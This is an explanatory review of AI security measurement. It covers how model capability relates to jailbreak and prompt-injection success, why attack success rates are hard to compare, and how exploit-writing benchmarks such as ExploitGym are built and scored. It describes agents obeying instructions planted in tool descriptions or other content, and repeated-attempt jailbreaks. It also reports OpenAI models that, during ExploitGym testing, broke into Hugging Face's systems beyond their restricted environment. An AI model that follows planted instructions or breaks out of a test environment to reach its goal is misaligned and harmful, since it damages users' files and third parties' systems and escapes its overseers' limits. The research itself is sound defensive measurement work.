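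About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. Among the tests of resistance to attack, three older ones, which use confusing or altered text to make a model answer wrongly, had correlations of 0.46 to 0.82 with capability. The other three, which test resistance to *jailbreaks* (attempts to get a model to fulfil requests it should refuse), had correlations of −0.28 to −0.43. More capable models therefore tended to be safer on the older tests and, if anything, slightly less safe on the jailbreak tests.

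In the older tests, a model resists the attack by working out what the altered text means, whereas a jailbreak can lead a model to do harm only if the model understands the text. Both kinds are called tests of adversarial robustness, but an average of their scores would be nearly meaningless.

The jailbreak correlations are weak, however. With 26 models, −0.28 is compatible with no relation, and −0.43 is only just distinguishable from chance. Ren and colleagues treat the low figures as a sign that jailbreak tests measure something other than capability. This is useful discriminant evidence, though they add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The much stronger correlations they found for hazardous knowledge, between −0.81 and −0.88, are easier to explain, because those tests rate a model as less safe when it knows more, and capable models know more.

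Studies since then have mostly found weak relations too, but in the other direction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. The correlation between a model's result on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the attack success rate was −0.31, meaning that attacks on more capable models tended to succeed less often. But if there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would still arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.3). Nguyen and colleagues found a similar correlation of −0.28 between attack success and results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their plot leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which were among the best at the ordinary tasks.

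Attack success seems to depend more on which company made the model and how it was trained than on how capable it is. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA Diamond, but Dziemian and colleagues report attack success rates of 8.5 per cent for Gemini and 4.8 per cent for Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell as capability rose, from 1.3 per cent for Haiku to 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus.

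Each of these rates is also the product of two others. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and gave no sign of it in about 53 per cent of those, which gives the 8.5 per cent. The 16 per cent is probably more relevant to someone whose files an agent has deleted.

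*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses an earlier competition, also found a negative correlation between capability and vulnerability. But looking at individual models, it concluded that there was "minimal to no consistent correlation". OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, for example, were about equally capable, but attacks on them succeeded at substantially different rates.

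A model's size predicts its security even less well than its capability does. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models with 210 attacks, the most effective of more than 194,000 that volunteers had written in an online game. In six model families that came in several sizes, the larger versions were not significantly more secure when the models answered without reasoning first, and they were occasionally less secure. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it more secure, except for two of the smallest models. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked 8th and 14th for security.

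How Bazinska and colleagues chose their attacks may partly explain why model size mattered so little. They tried every successful attack on seven models and kept those with the highest average scores. An attack that only one or two of the models could understand would have averaged poorly, so the final set favours attacks that most models can follow. If so, their results are closer to the conditional rate than to a raw rate, which includes cases where the model didn't understand the attack.

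Two other agent studies found that more capable models fell for attacks more often. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) tested small teams of agents in which one member tried to talk the others into a harmful action, such as sending a message without permission. The attacks succeeded 40 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and models that did better work were more likely to carry out the harmful actions. This may be partly because more capable models were also more persuasive attackers, since in at least one of the five settings, a debate, all the agents were copies of the same model.

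In the other study, *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions of tools that agents use. The attacks succeeded 99.7 per cent of the time against GPT-4o and 72.3 per cent against the smaller Qwen3 32B. Liu and colleagues conclude that the most capable models are often the most vulnerable, and that weaker ones sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow complicated instructions.

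The study's results support this less well than they first appear to. The study ranks the eight models by reputation and does not measure their capability, and all eight are now old. Most of Qwen3's advantage came from two of the six categories of attack. In one of these, running unauthorised commands, attacks on Qwen3 succeeded only 15 per cent of the time, but it completed 99 per cent of the users' own requests. In three other categories, attacks succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time. A general inability to follow instructions would not produce such an uneven pattern. Showing that Qwen3 was unable to follow the malicious instructions would require testing it on harmless instructions of the same complexity, hidden in the same place.

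GPT-5's results in *INFUSE* are better evidence that competence does not protect a model. Attacks on it succeeded 26.3 per cent of the time, about twice the rate for the newer GPT-5.4, and it completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of the attacked runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often took the planted instructions for a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the rest. It understood the instructions but could not reliably tell whose they were.

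None of these studies estimates the two rates separately across a wide range of models, so they can't settle whether refusal is improving fast enough to make up for better understanding. The evidence is clearer that incomprehension protects models less as they improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models lose less of their performance under attack, with an average loss of 33.1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. As a model comes to understand nearly every request, its raw attack success rate approaches its conditional rate. A developer who gave model A's safety training to a model that understood far more requests could expect a raw rate much closer to 90 per cent than to 18.

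## When attack success rates can be compared

Claude Opus 4.5 has several published attack success rates. In the hijacking competition discussed in the previous section, 0.5 per cent of the attempts against it succeeded. On a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With ten attempts the figure was 33.6 per cent, and with 100 it was 63 per cent. All four figures may be correct, but they measure different things, so a reader who compares the wrong one with a rival model's figure will draw the wrong conclusion.

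In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2025), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out conditions under which it makes sense to compare attack success rates. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (2024), they had concluded that these rates generally should not be compared across time, settings or systems.

### What the rate is an estimate of

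Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65 per cent of the goals in a test and an older one on 40 per cent. Anyone who concludes from this that the new attack is better is making a claim about goals and replies outside the test. The observed rate is an *estimate*, and the quantity it is meant to approximate is the *estimand*. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people who compare attack success rates are really comparing estimands, often without defining them.

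A *threat model* with three parts defines the estimand. The *criterion of success* determines which replies count as undesirable behaviour. In theory a perfect judge applies it, and the scorer in an actual test only approximates that judge. The *distribution of goals* covers the harmful things an attacker might ask for and how common each is, and a benchmark's list of requests is a sample from it. The *conditions* include what the attacker knows, what access they have and how much effort they can spend. A study also needs a counting rule for combining the results of several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

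The same model can have very different attack success rates under different test conditions. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest attack developed specially for that model succeeded 81 per cent. A company that tested its own model only with existing attacks could not fairly compare its result with the 81 per cent.

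Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the estimands are worth comparing for the claim in question. A trial comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this requirement, however many patients it had. *Measurement validity* means that each observed rate is a sound measurement of its estimand. Confidence intervals account for chance variation, so they don't fix a failure to meet either requirement.

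A precise measurement does not guarantee a sensible threat model. A study could define undesirable behaviour as any reply containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly, but the result would be irrelevant to safety.

### How many attempts count as one

An attack success rate usually counts goals rather than attempts, and many studies treat a goal as achieved if any of several attempts works.

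Chouldechova and colleagues found an example in a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own jailbreak succeeded on 89 per cent of goals and an established method, GCG, on 31 per cent. For each goal, Huang's method collected 392 replies, 8 under each of 49 model settings, and a program picked the most promising one for scoring. GCG refined each request over 500 steps but got only one reply to the final version.

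The effect of the extra replies is easy to calculate. If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

P(at least one success in *K* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success (*p* = 0.01), the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is about 98 per cent. Huang's method may still be better, but the comparison does not show that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also have scored GCG on the best of 392 versions of each request, taken from its 500 steps.

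Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often an attacker could succeed by repeating the plain request. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, which had compared 17 jailbreak methods, and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from 2023. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply was scored as a success. The best method in the original study had scored 88 per cent on that model, give or take 4 points, and most of the others were below 60. The two figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different scorers, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the scorers to agree in most cases.

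The success rate may also be inflated because the 50 attempts at each request used a very high *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. High temperatures can produce incoherent text, and a scorer that occasionally counts nonsense as a success has 50 chances to do so for each request.

A later experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, helps to separate the effect of repeated attempts from that of lenient scoring. They put 50 unaltered harmful requests to the same model 100 times each, at their software's default temperature. When the model answered each request only once, none of the three scorers counted any reply as a success. After 100 replies, the success rate was 100 per cent according to a program that looks for refusal phrases, 80 per cent according to a trained classifier, and 50 per cent according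 to a language model that rated how specific and convincing each reply was. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42 per cent. Repetition therefore seems to extract harmful replies from a model that refuses at first, but lenient scoring can double the measured success rate.

The formula applies to a single goal with a fixed *p*, but *p* differs between goals, so a published average is not enough to calculate the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose attacks on two models each succeed 10 per cent of the time on average. On one model, a tenth of the goals always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 10 per cent however often the attacker tries. On the other, every goal has a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt, so the rate exceeds 99 per cent after 50 attempts.

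Real models fall in between. Given the 4.7 per cent for Opus 4.5, the formula predicts a success rate of 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100, but the measured rate after 100 was only 63 per cent. CAISI repeated five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times, which raised their average success rate from 57 to 80 per cent. If every attack had had a 57 per cent chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once.

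Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this variation to predict the results of long attacks from short ones. They assume that the success chances of different goals follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and they estimate its shape from *n* attempts per goal. If *R*(*n*) is the share of goals achieved within *n* attempts, their prediction for a larger number *N* is

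*R*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *R*(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*b*

The exponent *b*, taken from the fitted curve, is small when many goals have a success chance near zero, and the success rate then rises slowly with more attempts. Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two scorers. Their predictions for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. Applying the simpler formula to each goal's observed success rate gave an average error of 12.04 points, largely because it assigns a zero chance of success to any goal with no successes in 100 attempts. The prediction still depends on the scorer and the choice of requests, and different requests could have a different curve.

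Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that an attack that randomly changes the spelling of a request did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the 15th. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues report a larger reversal on another small model, Vicuna. An attack that rewords requests had a success rate of 64 per cent with up to 25 replies, while one that sets requests in a story had a rate of 32 per cent with 1 reply. When both were allowed 5 replies, the rewording attack's rate fell to 16 per cent and the story attack's rose to 66 per cent. The researchers had also reduced the number of separate searches that the rewording attack could make, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change. Since neither ranking is the true one, there is good reason to publish a curve of success against attempts.

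### How scorer errors create differences

Even when two studies use the same counting rule, the scorer can make mistakes. Let α be the true attack success rate. The scorer's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it accepts, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. With one attempt per goal, real successes add TPR × α to the reported rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − α), so

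expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have the same true success rate of 0.5, and the scorer is right 80 per cent of the time on both. Yet the expected measured success rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The table shows the error rates these figures imply.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
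| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Real successes accepted, per 100 goals | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Failures wrongly accepted, per 100 goals | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Scorer's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

The scorer misses more real successes on A and counts more failures as successes on B. Readers could not detect this problem from its overall accuracy, or even from its accuracy on each system.

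Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which scorers often misclassified one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based scorer gave attack success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A ChatGPT scorer reversed the order, with 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

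Researchers who know the error rates can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction and a confidence interval whenever a language model does the scoring. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a small set of human-labelled replies and uses the same relation to adjust a pass mark. For example, if a developer will accept a true failure rate of 5 per cent and the scorer has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, the expected observed rate at that limit is 14 per cent.

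False positives matter most for well-protected models. If attacks really succeed 1 per cent of the time, a scorer with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 will report a success rate of nearly 6 per cent, and most of those successes will be false positives. Repeated attempts make this worse because false positives accumulate by the same formula as real successes. A scorer that wrongly accepts 1 per cent of harmless replies has about a 98 per cent chance of accepting at least one of 392 such replies.

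*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how often automated scoring misleads researchers. The researchers attacked four openly available models in five ways, including simply repeating the request. People then checked 6,642 replies that an automated scorer had classed as harmful and judged only 1,437 of them harmful. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a request had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its "harmful" replies that people agreed were harmful.

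The study's headline claim, that automated scorers do little better than a coin flip, needs qualifying because it comes from testing four other scorers on a balanced selection of these replies, all of which the first scorer had marked as successes. Replies that one scorer has wrongly marked as successes are likely to be hard for others, and easy cases such as plain refusals were mostly absent. Nobody labelled the replies that the first scorer rejected, so the study can't show how many real successes that scorer missed. The evidence that errors vary by model and attack is more useful, because it means a correction estimated on one model may be wrong for the next.

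Scorers can also disagree without either being wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that the six popular scorers it compares define success differently. In the main experiment by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, attacks that translated requests into less common languages ranked first of eight methods when scored by the program that looks for refusal phrases (96.0 per cent) and last when scored by the language model (2.7 per cent). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final replies and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English. Such a reply is a success if the criterion is "did not refuse" and a failure if it is "gave harmful help", so here too a model that has misunderstood its task can look unsafe or safe depending on the scorer.

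### Requests that break no rule

Even a perfect scorer cannot make up for badly chosen requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Depending on the model, between 31 and 52 per cent of them succeeded with no jailbreak at all, and in some categories 80 per cent or more did. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests to find out why, and found that the adult content category included a question about tips for using dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid a model to answer.

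They checked the ten requests about political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many began with "Can you", so a model could reply that it was able to help without producing any campaign material. Llama 3 refused the one request that was clearly prohibited. A model that did the same and answered the other nine would have an attack success rate of 90 per cent in this category, though its behaviour would be largely defensible.

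Chu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 80 per cent for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues reject that conclusion. They also doubt comparisons between categories, since one category may contain much harder requests than another. Such comparisons would be reasonable if the requests in each category were representative of what real users ask.

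### What to report, and when not to measure

Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations. Researchers should define what they are measuring, preferably with a threat model. They should choose comparable estimands that would support the conclusion they want to draw. They should check that complying with each request would meet the criterion of success. Finally, they should report the scorer's error rates separately for each system and attack, and correct for them where necessary. This last step takes the most work because it requires human labels for every combination of system and attack.

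Later work mostly extends this advice. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues recommend comparing every attack with the unaltered request, using the same number of replies for each. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for reporting how success varies across an attack's settings, because the best single setting misses some requests that succeed under others. A developer who fixed only the weaknesses exposed by the best setting could leave the model vulnerable to those requests.

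*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) is less demanding. It acknowledges that the rate varies with chance and with an attack's settings, but keeps the rate, calling it "widely used, interpretable, and suitable for comparison with prior work". It reports each rate alongside the share of unsafe replies to the unaltered requests, which would have exposed the problem with Chu's political questions. But wide use does not make the rate comparable with those in earlier studies, whose criteria, requests and counting rules may all have differed.

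AI companies still report these rates in incompatible ways. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four developers in spring 2026. Anthropic gave results for several different numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score on an internal test of known attacks, Meta used a public benchmark, and Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models. In August, OpenAI reported that indirect attacks on its GPT-5.6 models succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time for Sol, 3.32 for Terra and 2.94 for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Those three rates can reasonably be compared if the attacks and scoring were the same. The difference between Sol's 3.77 per cent and the 4.7 per cent for Opus 4.5 would be very weak evidence of which model is safer, because the attacks came from different sources and the tests used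 different tasks.

Some *red teaming*, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, needs none of this. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that only looks for examples of failure, which can reveal dangers that nobody thought to measure. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports, for example, that participants in the hijacking competition found at least one successful attack against every model. A single confirmed success proves that a model can be hijacked, whatever the counting rule, but it does not show how often that would happen.

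## How benchmarks of exploit writing are built and what they found

When the model is the attacker, a program can check whether the attack worked, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful enough to count. Designers still have to choose what to count, and in *ExploitGym*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has between 0 and 210 successes depending on that choice.

### From puzzles to real software

Early tests of AI hacking skill used the format of *capture-the-flag* contests, where players break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Cybench consists of 40 such puzzles. Scoring is simple because nobody could guess the flag. But Wang and colleagues note that these puzzles mostly use invented flaws in fairly small programs, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would attack software that people run.

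CyberGym, which a team at the University of California, Berkeley released in 2025, uses real flaws instead. It has 1,507 tasks from 188 large software projects, according to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026). The model has to find an input that triggers a known flaw, which is a proof of concept and well short of an exploit. Models quickly became good at this. Tech Jack Solutions, which collected published CyberGym scores, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 83.1 per cent in April 2026. That score covers all 1,507 tasks, so it can't be compared with the results in the original CyberGym paper, which used a sample of 300.

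Reproducing a flaw does not show whether a model could exploit or repair it. In May 2025, *BountyBench*, by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, scored detection, exploitation and repair separately. It used 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. Each flaw had earned its finder a *bug bounty*, a reward for reporting a flaw, of between $10 and $30,485. In the Detect task, the model has to find a flaw and prove it by exploiting it. In the Exploit task, it receives the details of a particular flaw and has to exploit that one. In the Patch task, it has to repair the flaw.

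BountyBench counts an exploit as successful only if it works against the flawed software and fails against a repaired version, which shows that the exploit depends on that flaw. For example, one flaw let a user of a web platform delete somebody else's project, so the scorer checks whether the project has been deleted. A patch passes if it stops the researchers' own exploit without breaking the software's normal functions. Every flaw therefore needs a working exploit and a working patch, and Zhang and colleagues describe adding a flaw to the benchmark as very labour-intensive.

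In their results, which are now dated, the agent that was best at patching flaws was the worst at exploiting them. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, patched 90 per cent of the flaws and exploited 32.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Code patched 87.5 per cent and exploited 57.5 per cent. The other agents, which the researchers built themselves, patched 45 to 60 per cent and exploited 40 to 67.5 per cent. These figures alone do not show whether Codex was less able to write exploits or more likely to refuse. There were also only 40 tasks, so each one changes a score by 2.5 percentage points.

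By the spring of 2026, the available tests had become too easy. In its initial testing, Anthropic found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits, but this was hard to see on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

### What an ExploitGym task contains

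ExploitGym came out of two separate projects. Nico Schiller, at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, had started on a prototype when one of CyberGym's authors gave a talk there, and the two groups found that they were planning similar tests. They published the benchmark about three months later, in May 2026. University researchers designed it, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design, helped arrange access to models and assisted with some of the experiments.

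Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs in 161 open-source projects, including widely used video and encryption software. Most of these 520 are from CyberGym's collection. Another 185 tasks come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers, and 193 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

Turning old bug reports into fair tasks took a lot of filtering. The researchers had to rebuild each program as it was before the fix and confirm that the input still triggered the flaw. For V8, they kept fewer than half of the 403 candidates. Some flaws in ordinary programs had no published input to trigger them, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one and the researchers checked it by hand. For some kernel flaws, the public record held a complete exploit, which the researchers cut down until it only triggered the flaw.

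They also had to block ways of getting the secret without an exploit. For instance, V8's testing tool normally has functions that can read files or run commands, so the researchers disabled them. They excluded some programs altogether because running commands is part of their purpose.

The model receives the source code, the description of the flaw and the triggering input, along with build instructions, a compiled copy of the program and its launch settings. By default, it does not get the official patch, which would reveal exactly what was wrong. Researchers can add or withhold the patch, the description and the triggering input separately to measure how much a model depends on each. The model prepares its attack in one isolated environment and tries it on a copy of the program running in another, which it can reset at any time.

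The model can reach the internet only through a filter that allows it to install ordinary software. This limits the damage it could do and prevents it from looking up published exploits. Such restrictions can fail. In July, OpenAI was testing its own models on ExploitGym with limited internet access and without production safeguards. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Decipher reports that they were trying to solve the benchmark.

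ExploitGym has no tasks on Windows, iOS or Android. It also gives no partial credit, so a model that nearly completes an exploit scores the same as one that does nothing. *ExploitBench*, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed at about the same time, scores progress on V8 flaws in five tiers. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 points out of 16 and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51, but Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 on only two. The comparison is less even because Mythos Preview occasionally received hints from a person. Still, GPT-5.5 earned more than half of Mythos Preview's points with less than a tenth as many finished exploits, so benchmark results need to specify whether they measure partial progress or finished exploits.

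### Checking which flaw the model used

For each run that retrieved the secret, Wang and colleagues had two AI judges decide whether the model had used the intended flaw. One judge ran on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.6. When they disagreed, a person decided.

To test the judges, two of the researchers independently labelled 59 of these runs, covering different models and all three kinds of software. They set aside one run that neither could classify. Of the other 58 runs, 30 had used the intended flaw and 28 had not. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with the human labels on all 58 runs and the Claude judge on 56. In both mistakes, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that had used a different flaw.

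Getting 58 out of 58 answers correct is a good result for automated scoring, but the error rate could still be around 5 per cent. In the main experiments, the two judges agreed on 294 of 313 runs, and people settled the other 19.

The 313 runs do not include those of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The researchers tested these two models in collaboration with Anthropic, and only the Claude judge scored their runs. That judge wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 runs that had used another flaw, or about 7 per cent, so Mythos Preview's count of 157 tasks may be slightly too high. Correcting for this error rate would lower it to about 152. A rate based on two mistakes is very uncertain, but even at 23 per cent, near the top of the plausible range, Mythos Preview would have about 136 successes, still more than GPT-5.5's 120.

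### One model, four results

The table gives the results of the two strongest models in May. Each model had one attempt at each task, with a limit of two hours.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the secret | 210 of 898 | 226 of 898 | Ability to break into the program through any flaw, with software defences off |
| Used the intended flaw | 120 of 898 | 157 of 898 | Skill at exploiting a particular known flaw, with software defences off |
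| Succeeded again with software defences on | 21 of 120 | 45 of 157 | How much of that success survives standard defences |
| Made progress with OpenAI's default filters on | None | Not applicable | Whether the filters stop an undisguised request |

In 90 of its 210 break-ins, GPT-5.5 used a flaw other than the one in the task. Wang and colleagues read the records of such runs and found that the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one. More rarely, it had decided that the intended flaw was unusable and looked for another. An attacker would not care which flaw worked, so the full 210 is the more relevant figure for someone worried about what GPT-5.5 could break into.

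Wang and colleagues nevertheless treat the 120 as the main score. Old software often has several flaws, and a model may already know about an easier one, so if any break-in counted, two models with the same score might have done very different tasks. The stricter count also suits defenders, who often need to know how serious one particular flaw is. Counting this way widens Mythos Preview's lead from 8 per cent on secrets to 31 per cent on intended flaws.

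Wang and colleagues did the main runs without the defences that normally protect this software. These include unpredictable memory layouts, hidden marker values that reveal when something has overwritten part of a program's memory, a sandbox that contains damage inside the browser engine, and limits on which parts of the kernel an ordinary user can reach. Researchers can switch each defence on or off. After the main runs, the team switched on standard defences and retested each model on the tasks it had solved. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 21 of its 120 tasks and Mythos Preview on 45 of its 157.

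Nobody ran GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark with the defences on, so the 21 is not its score on a properly defended version. The second test left out the 778 tasks the model had failed and the 90 it had solved through another flaw. The model had made only one attempt at each of the failed tasks, so it might have solved a few of them on a second try, even with the defences on.

The comparison may also overstate the effect of the defences, because a model that solves a task once will not necessarily solve it again, even under identical conditions. GPT-5.5 may have failed some of the 99 tasks the second time by chance. A repeat with the defences off would have shown how many. Running every task several times in both conditions would be best, but it would be expensive. Wang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.5 cost $34.55 per task on average, so a single pass through the benchmark cost about $31,000.

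The drop is still so large that chance is unlikely to explain most of it, and one of the researchers' examples shows the effect of the defences. GPT-5.4 began with an input that crashed only a developer version of V8 and caused a harmless error in the normal one. It turned this into a complete exploit with the defences off, but could not do so once they were back on.

The last row of the table gives GPT-5.5's results with OpenAI's default filters on and the benchmark's ordinary instructions, which openly ask for an exploit. The filters stopped the model before it used any tools in 88.2 per cent of cases. In the rest, an average of 4.4 requests to the model succeeded, and it got no further than examining the target.

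The zero does not show how hard the filters are to defeat. Nobody disguised the requests or tried to get around the block, so a determined user's attack success rate could be higher. The result also does not show that the filters can tell attackers from defenders. A filter that blocked all security work would produce the same zero, and it would also stop people from testing their own software.

### Where the models succeeded

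Results differ greatly between kinds of software, which the totals do not show. Each cell in the next table gives the number of tasks a model solved by exploiting the intended flaw with defences off, then how many of those it solved again with defences on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
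| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Mythos Preview has the higher total, but GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many kernel tasks and also did better on them with the defences on. Wang and colleagues consider success on the kernel an especially strong sign of advanced skill. The kernel's behaviour depends heavily on its exact version and on what else the machine is doing, and a crash leaves little information about what went wrong. Someone responsible for Linux servers could reasonably have worried more about GPT-5.5 than about Mythos Preview.

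Exploiting a flaw is also much harder than reproducing it. Mythos Preview reproduced 83.1 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym but exploited only 107 (about 21 per cent) of ExploitGym's 520 flaws in ordinary programs. Most of those 520 come from the same collection as CyberGym's, and the model already had an input that triggered each one. The gap probably overstates the difference in difficulty, because some of ExploitGym's flaws may be impossible to exploit.

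Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than Opus 4.6, the model it replaced. It spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, against 67 for Opus 4.6. The records show that both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early after judging that the flaw could not be exploited. Their scores therefore reflect persistence as well as skill, and different instructions might have raised them. The instructions already differed slightly among the seven models, since Mythos Preview had an extra file of guidance.

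More time also helped some models but not others. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24 per cent. The researchers then gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 up to six hours per task. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes in the first half hour and then made almost no further progress, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when time ran out. A two-hour limit is therefore close to a fair test of Opus 4.6 but underestimates Mythos Preview.

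A group of models can solve more tasks than any one of them alone. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 solved tasks in common, and each solved dozens that the other did not. Together, the seven models solved 190 tasks in the two-hour runs, and the six-hour runs raised the total to 239. An attacker with access to several models could try them all, so the combined figure is arguably a better guide to what was possible in May than the best individual score of 157.

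### Trusted access as a testing condition

The difference between 120 and zero for GPT-5.5 comes mainly from OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which switched off the filters for the main tests. Without that access, outside researchers could have measured little except the filters. Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program.

Some models still refused tasks because of their training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 times, and GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, refused 23 times. Even if GPT-5.4 had succeeded on every task it refused, its total would have risen only from 54 to 90, so refusals cannot explain why it was behind GPT-5.5. The same calculation raises GLM-5.1's total from 4 to 27, a much larger proportional increase.

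AI companies have since begun to offer different levels of safeguards as separate products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that apply and pass a check.

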